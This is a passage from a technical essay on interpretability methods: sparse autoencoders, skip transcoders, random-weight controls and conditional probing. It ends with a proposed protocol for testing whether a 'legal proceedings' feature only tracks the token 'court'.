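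Averaging over many wordings should help, just as averaging over many texts isolates position. In Noël's data, 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, 40% was specific to the evaluation announcement, and 32% was specific to the other announcement. If the wordings' effects are independent, averaging all 36 directions would raise the common share to about 70%. The common part could still be something like exam vocabulary, which all six evaluation announcements might share.

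Noël also found problems with the set of 400 prompts that several studies use to score their directions. A simple classifier that used only word counts separated the set's two classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. Noël then took the pairs behind one published set of directions and randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, which removes any consistent meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score is the best result from any layer, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to do well. Noël concludes that these scores are poor evidence that models represent being tested, not that models fail to represent it.

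### A linear path around the features

Methods for finding circuits have their own way of taking part of the signal out of the features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts what an MLP block does. It takes the block's input $x$ and uses a few active features to predict the block's output, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path around the features:

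$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b+W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

$z$ holds the feature strengths, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a learned matrix that can reproduce any part of the output that is a fixed linear function of the input. The features only have to account for the rest. In that paper's tests, skip transcoders had a better trade-off between interpretable features and accurate predictions than SAEs.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gemma Scope 2*, a Google DeepMind release of SAEs and transcoders, that the linear path leads to cleaner circuits. In their view, it carries information that the block passes on or rotates, while the features mainly represent what is new or nonlinear.

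A block with one input and one output shows what this does to an explanation. Suppose the block computes

$$y=0.5x+\max(0,\,x-2).$$

A skip transcoder can put $0.5x$ on the linear path and use one feature that is active only when $x$ is above 2. If $x$ is 3, the path contributes 1.5 and the feature contributes 1. If $x$ is 1, the output is 0.5 but no feature is active, so someone who looked only at the features would conclude that the block had done nothing.

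The linear path is therefore part of the mechanism, even if leaving it out makes the features easier to read. It could carry a text's subject as well as formatting or token identity, if the block handles the subject linearly. In a circuit diagram, its contribution appears as a direct link between an earlier feature and a later one, with no feature from this block in between.

The division isn't unique, because the same function can also be written as

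$$y=1.5x-2+\max(0,\,2-x).$$

Now the linear path has a slope of 1.5, and the feature is active when $x$ is below 2. Both versions are exact, but training favours the one whose feature is active less often. The feature therefore marks large values if $x$ is usually small in the text, and small values if $x$ is usually large.

A skip path can isolate a nuisance if its input is limited. *Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure* (2026) uses one to analyse recordings of cell activity. The path receives only an aggregate image, which contains the static background but not the timing of brief bursts of activity. The background disappeared from the network's compressed representation, and the bursts stood out more clearly. A skip transcoder's skip path, however, receives the MLP block's whole input.

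Some evidence suggests that a linear path can improve reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLP blocks of Gemma 3 4B and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This simplified model matched the original's predictions better than one built from transcoders, even though it reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately. Adding more terms, including a skip path, improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

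The linear part of an MLP block may still be important. The experiment added the skip path to pruned neurons, not to a transcoder, and the trained map may already have compensated for much of what the path would supply.

No published study seems to have shown a circuit changing after this kind of split. Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest, because they compared circuits built from transcoder features with circuits built from neurons and found that the two overlapped a great deal. For all but one of the transcoders they tested, at least 40% of the circuit features in the last third of the layers corresponded to single neurons. Features that didn't correspond to neurons varied more from one training run to the next, so some of the differences between circuits probably come from the transcoder's training.

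A direct test would compare circuits for the same prompts using transcoders with and without the skip path. *Gemma Scope 2* includes both kinds for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The first MLP block would be a good place to start, since Chang and Bergen found that bigram subnetworks are concentrated there. A linear path could absorb part of the next-word prediction.

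## How could a split in a language model be checked?

Comparing circuits with and without a linear path would show whether the split changes the explanation, but not which explanation is more accurate. Pampari and colleagues had outside evidence to judge accuracy for ChromBPNet, such as a protein that the cells don't make and data from a second enzyme. Most of their checks have a counterpart for language models. Researchers have run some of these, but mostly on ordinary SAEs rather than ones that split off a nuisance signal.

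### Accurate reconstructions from the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from few active features and still learn the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

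When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of these three kinds came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features (a cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

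With so many directions in so few dimensions, different sets of 20 can add up to nearly the same point. A split has the same problem, because part of one term can move to the other without changing the sum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability questions have several incompatible answers that fit equally well, and that researchers should then report all of them instead of picking one.

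### Looking for context in the token table

Pampari and colleagues searched their bias model for transcription factor motifs. The corresponding check on a tokenized SAE is whether its table has absorbed context. One way to test this is to train one table on court judgments and another on sports news, then compare their entries for "court". The comparison needs a "legal" direction, which should come from other words, such as "hearing". If the entry for "court" lies further along that direction in the table trained on judgments, the table has absorbed some of the topic, and the split is wrong for that token. Tables trained on different text will differ somewhat anyway, so the shift for "court" should be larger than the shift for a word like "Tuesday", which means the same in both.

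Researchers can also inspect an entry using the model's weights. Liu and Deng multiplied each SAE feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find which next tokens it promotes. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing a feature that this method linked to a token changed that token's logit more than removing a matched feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. They didn't study token tables, but the same multiplication would show whether the entry for "court" also contains a guess about the next word. Whether such a guess counts against the split depends on what the researcher meant the table to hold, which is best decided beforehand.

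### Models that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control for language models, in which researchers run the whole analysis on a system that can't contain the property they're looking for and see whether they find it anyway. The GATA1 motif in cells without GATA factors was a control of this kind.

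Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this with SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token vectors, and others had random ones. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that "court", for example, had no consistent representation. For each of 100 features per SAE, a Llama model wrote a description and then used it to judge which highlighted words had really activated the feature.

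In the larger models, feature descriptions were about as accurate for random transformers as for trained ones. Their accuracy was close to chance in the control without consistent token vectors. A consistent vector for each token therefore seems to be enough to produce easily described features, even when the rest of the network has learned nothing. For example, a feature in one copy with random weights responded to the word "small".

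Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models and stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had well-described features whose activity was spread over many tokens.

A transformer with random weights would be a good test for a token table, although no published study seems to have combined the two. Its activations preserve token identity but contain no learned information about topics, so few describable features should remain once the table accounts for the tokens. If the remaining features were still as easy to describe as those of a trained model, either the table would have missed much of the token information or the score would be measuring something else. Some features for word pairs might remain, because even random attention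 mixes in earlier tokens.

Randomising every weight is much more drastic than studying a cell that lacks one protein. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests milder controls, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained model. The closest match to the GATA1 control would be a model trained on text without legal material. If the method still found a "legal proceedings" feature in that model, the feature would have to reflect something other than legal proceedings.

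### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. One baseline fixed the decoder's feature directions at random values. A softer version let each direction move, but only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. The table gives results for one kind of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept (0.5 is chance). Editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a place, such as its country, without changing others.

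| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft version also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but calling the soft version "random" understates how much it learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction, about 30 times the value expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions. The soft version's encoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is all that the interpretability score measures. With a random encoder, only about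 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in every comparison of reconstruction, and in about two thirds of the comparisons of probing and editing. The baselines are most useful for judging the size of an improvement. If adding a token table increased the apparent complexity of features equally in a trained SAE and in one with a random encoder, the increase would not show that the trained features had become more abstract.

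Learned features can clearly beat random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random one of the same width on 16 tests. The researchers decided beforehand to stop crediting the learned features if the random SAE scored within noise of the trained one on at least eight tests. On additional biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score from 0 to 1.

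### Inserting words into neutral text

Marginal footprinting, which measures the model's response to a motif in random DNA, also has a counterpart. Let $s_b^w$ be a neutral passage with the word $w$ inserted, $s_b^{u}$ the same passage with an unrelated word of similar frequency in the same place, and $a$ the feature's highest strength in the passage. Over $B$ passages, the word's effect is

$$E(w)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[a(s_b^{w})-a(s_b^{u})\big].$$

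After a successful split, inserting "court" should have little effect on a feature meant to represent legal proceedings. A feature that never activates would also pass this test, so the researcher should also insert sentences about legal proceedings that don't contain the word and check that the feature responds.

Ma and colleagues, whose token-injection test works similarly, also set cutoffs for their counterexamples. If a feature's highest strength on the original reasoning texts was 10, a non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample when it raised the feature above 5. A paraphrase of a reasoning text counted only when the feature stayed below 0.5, which is almost inactive. But the language model searching for counterexamples had up to ten rounds to find three of each type, and a search that long might find them even for many reasonable features.

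### Two vocabularies instead of two enzymes

ATAC-seq and DNase-seq agreed better after ChromBPNet's correction, even though their enzymes have different biases. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often learn different features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that such SAEs share only about 30% of their features. Standard scores don't reveal this difference. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can function alike without having the same features. In its tests on Pythia 160M, training on 50 million tokens instead of 5 million raised single-feature probing accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.730.

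A higher share of matching features between SAEs after a split would be encouraging, but SAEs trained on the same model and text can share the same nuisance. A better test would use two language models with different vocabularies, so that a word like "arbitration" is one token in one model and several in the other. The researcher would run both models on the same documents and measure how well their features agree from sentence to sentence. If the split removes token identity and keeps meaning, agreement should rise, especially for words that the two models divide differently. A failure to rise would be evidence against the split, but a rise would support it only if the features still distinguished between topics, since features that never changed would agree perfectly.

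Any such comparison needs several training runs. Chanin trained four closely related SAE variants from three starting points each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and on several others, a different variant scored best from each starting point. Even for a single fixed SAE, automated interpretability scores from two evaluations have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

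### Data with a known answer

Artificial data can also show whether a benchmark rewards the right features. Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates activations from 16,384 known directions. Some of these directions can be active only when a more general one is. He trained 35 SAEs on this data and added a perfect one with the true directions and strengths.

A good score on spurious correlation removal, one of the benchmarks he tested, is poor evidence for a split, even though the benchmark is meant to measure something close to one. It trains a classifier on examples where two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the features most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. At the usual setting of ten removed features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.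 One possible reason is that it needs only one feature for the unwanted property, so the other nine removals do damage. With 500 features removed, SAEs closer to the truth tended to score worse (correlation −0.64).

Probing with a few features was a much better measure of how well an SAE had recovered the true features, but its scores levelled off near the maximum. When a probe could use up to 16 features to detect one true feature, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

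A benchmark for token tables could give each artificial token a fixed vector and add context features that occur more often with some tokens than others. If the true vector for "court" had no legal component but the trained entry had one of 0.9, the entry would wrongly include an effect of context. The benchmark would catch errors in training, but it couldn't show whether real language models add token and context effects together, because its data would be constructed by adding them.

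Models trained on board games are real networks for which part of the right answer is known, because researchers know where every piece is. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from chess models with random weights. SAEs therefore do not always look successful on random models.

### What the activations add to the word

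Conditional probing tests what information activations contain beyond a stated baseline, without removing anything from them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed it in *Conditional probing* (2021) because the usual comparison can be misleading. Researchers used to train one probe on the activations $\phi$ and another on a baseline $B$, such as the word's identity, and subtract the second score from the first.

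Suppose 90 of 100 words can only be a noun or only a verb, and the other 10, like "run", can be either. Predicting part of speech from word identity gets the 90 right and, by guessing, half of the other 10, for an accuracy of 95%. Suppose also that the activations record the part of speech only for the 10 ambiguous words. A probe on the activations gets those 10 right and guesses on the other 90, for an accuracy of 55%. The usual comparison subtracts the word-identity accuracy from the probe's accuracy, and the result of −40 points makes the activations look useless.

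Conditional probing instead gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi])-\text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives both inputs side by side, with zeros in place of the activations in the second term. In the example, the two scores are 100% and 95%, so the activations add 5 percentage points.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, an early language model with two context-sensitive layers. The usual comparison showed part-of-speech information falling from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing showed a smaller drop, from 0.22 to 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was information that word identity already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model, part-of-speech information that wasn't in the input vectors also lasted into much deeper layers than the usual comparison suggested.

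Deleting the baseline from the activations can give a different answer from a conditional probe, because the deletion can also remove part of the context's contribution. In the earlier example, "court" added 0.6 to a law direction and 0.8 to a sport direction, and legal context added 1 to the law direction. Deleting the word's direction changes the context's contribution from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which removes 36% of its squared length. A conditional probe leaves the contribution intact because it receives the word separately and can account for its effect.

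Conditional probing shows that information is available to the chosen kind of probe, but not that the model uses it. It also can't find context hidden in a token table, because each entry depends only on the token and adds no information beyond the token's identity. The baseline should contain only the suspected nuisance. If it included all the words in a passage, it would predict the topic almost perfectly, and even a genuine topic feature would add nothing.

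### Testing a "legal proceedings" feature

Suppose a feature is labeled "legal proceedings", but someone suspects it only tracks the token "court". The researcher should choose the passages and cutoffs before looking at any results. Liu and Deng's weight-based method is a quick first step, which multiplies the feature's encoder weights by each token's input vector to show which tokens should activate the feature directly. Finding "court" at the top of the list would strengthen the suspicion, but finding it lower wouldn't rule it out, because in Llama-3.1-8B this method identified hardly any features beyond the first third of the layers.

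The main test uses legal passages and tennis reports, each written once with "court" and once with another word in its place. The researcher records the feature's highest strength in each passage and averages these values over many passages. The table shows four possible results.

| Legal, "court" | Legal, "tribunal" | Tennis, "court" | Tennis, "grass" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 | It tracks the token |
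| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | It tracks "court" in its legal sense |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 | It may track legal proceedings |
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | A token table may have absorbed legal context |

The researcher should drop the name "legal proceedings" if "court" activates the feature at least half as strongly in tennis reports as in legal passages. This cutoff is arbitrary, but it matches the one Ma and colleagues used for false positives. If the feature passes but loses more than half its strength when "tribunal" replaces "court", the researcher should narrow the name to the legal sense of "court". The outcome in the last row is possible only after a split. If the feature ignores "court" in judgments but responds to "tribunal", the researcher should inspect the table's entry for "court" and reject the split for that word if the entry contains legal context.

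A feature that passes should then go through conditional probing, with the presence of "court" as the baseline. Half of the passages on each topic contain the word, so the baseline alone predicts the topic with 50% accuracy. If the feature's strength varies around the averages in the table with a standard deviation of 3, adding the feature raises accuracy to about 89% in the third row, but only to 57% in the first.

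The researcher should also repeat the search on 20 copies of the model with random weights, keeping the best "legal" feature from each. This is a demanding comparison, because a random copy may have a feature for "judge", so the legal passages shouldn't all share any one legal word. If $k$ of the $B$ copies do at least as well as the real feature, the chance of such a result without any learned legal feature is about

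$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With 20 copies, $p$ is below 0.05 only if none of them matches the real feature. If any copy does, the researcher should drop the claim that the feature reflects something the model learned about legal proceedings.

The random copies take up most of the computing time. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one high-end graphics processor to select and test 100 features by token injection. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on similar hardware to train a single SAE, so training 20 SAEs would take about ten days.
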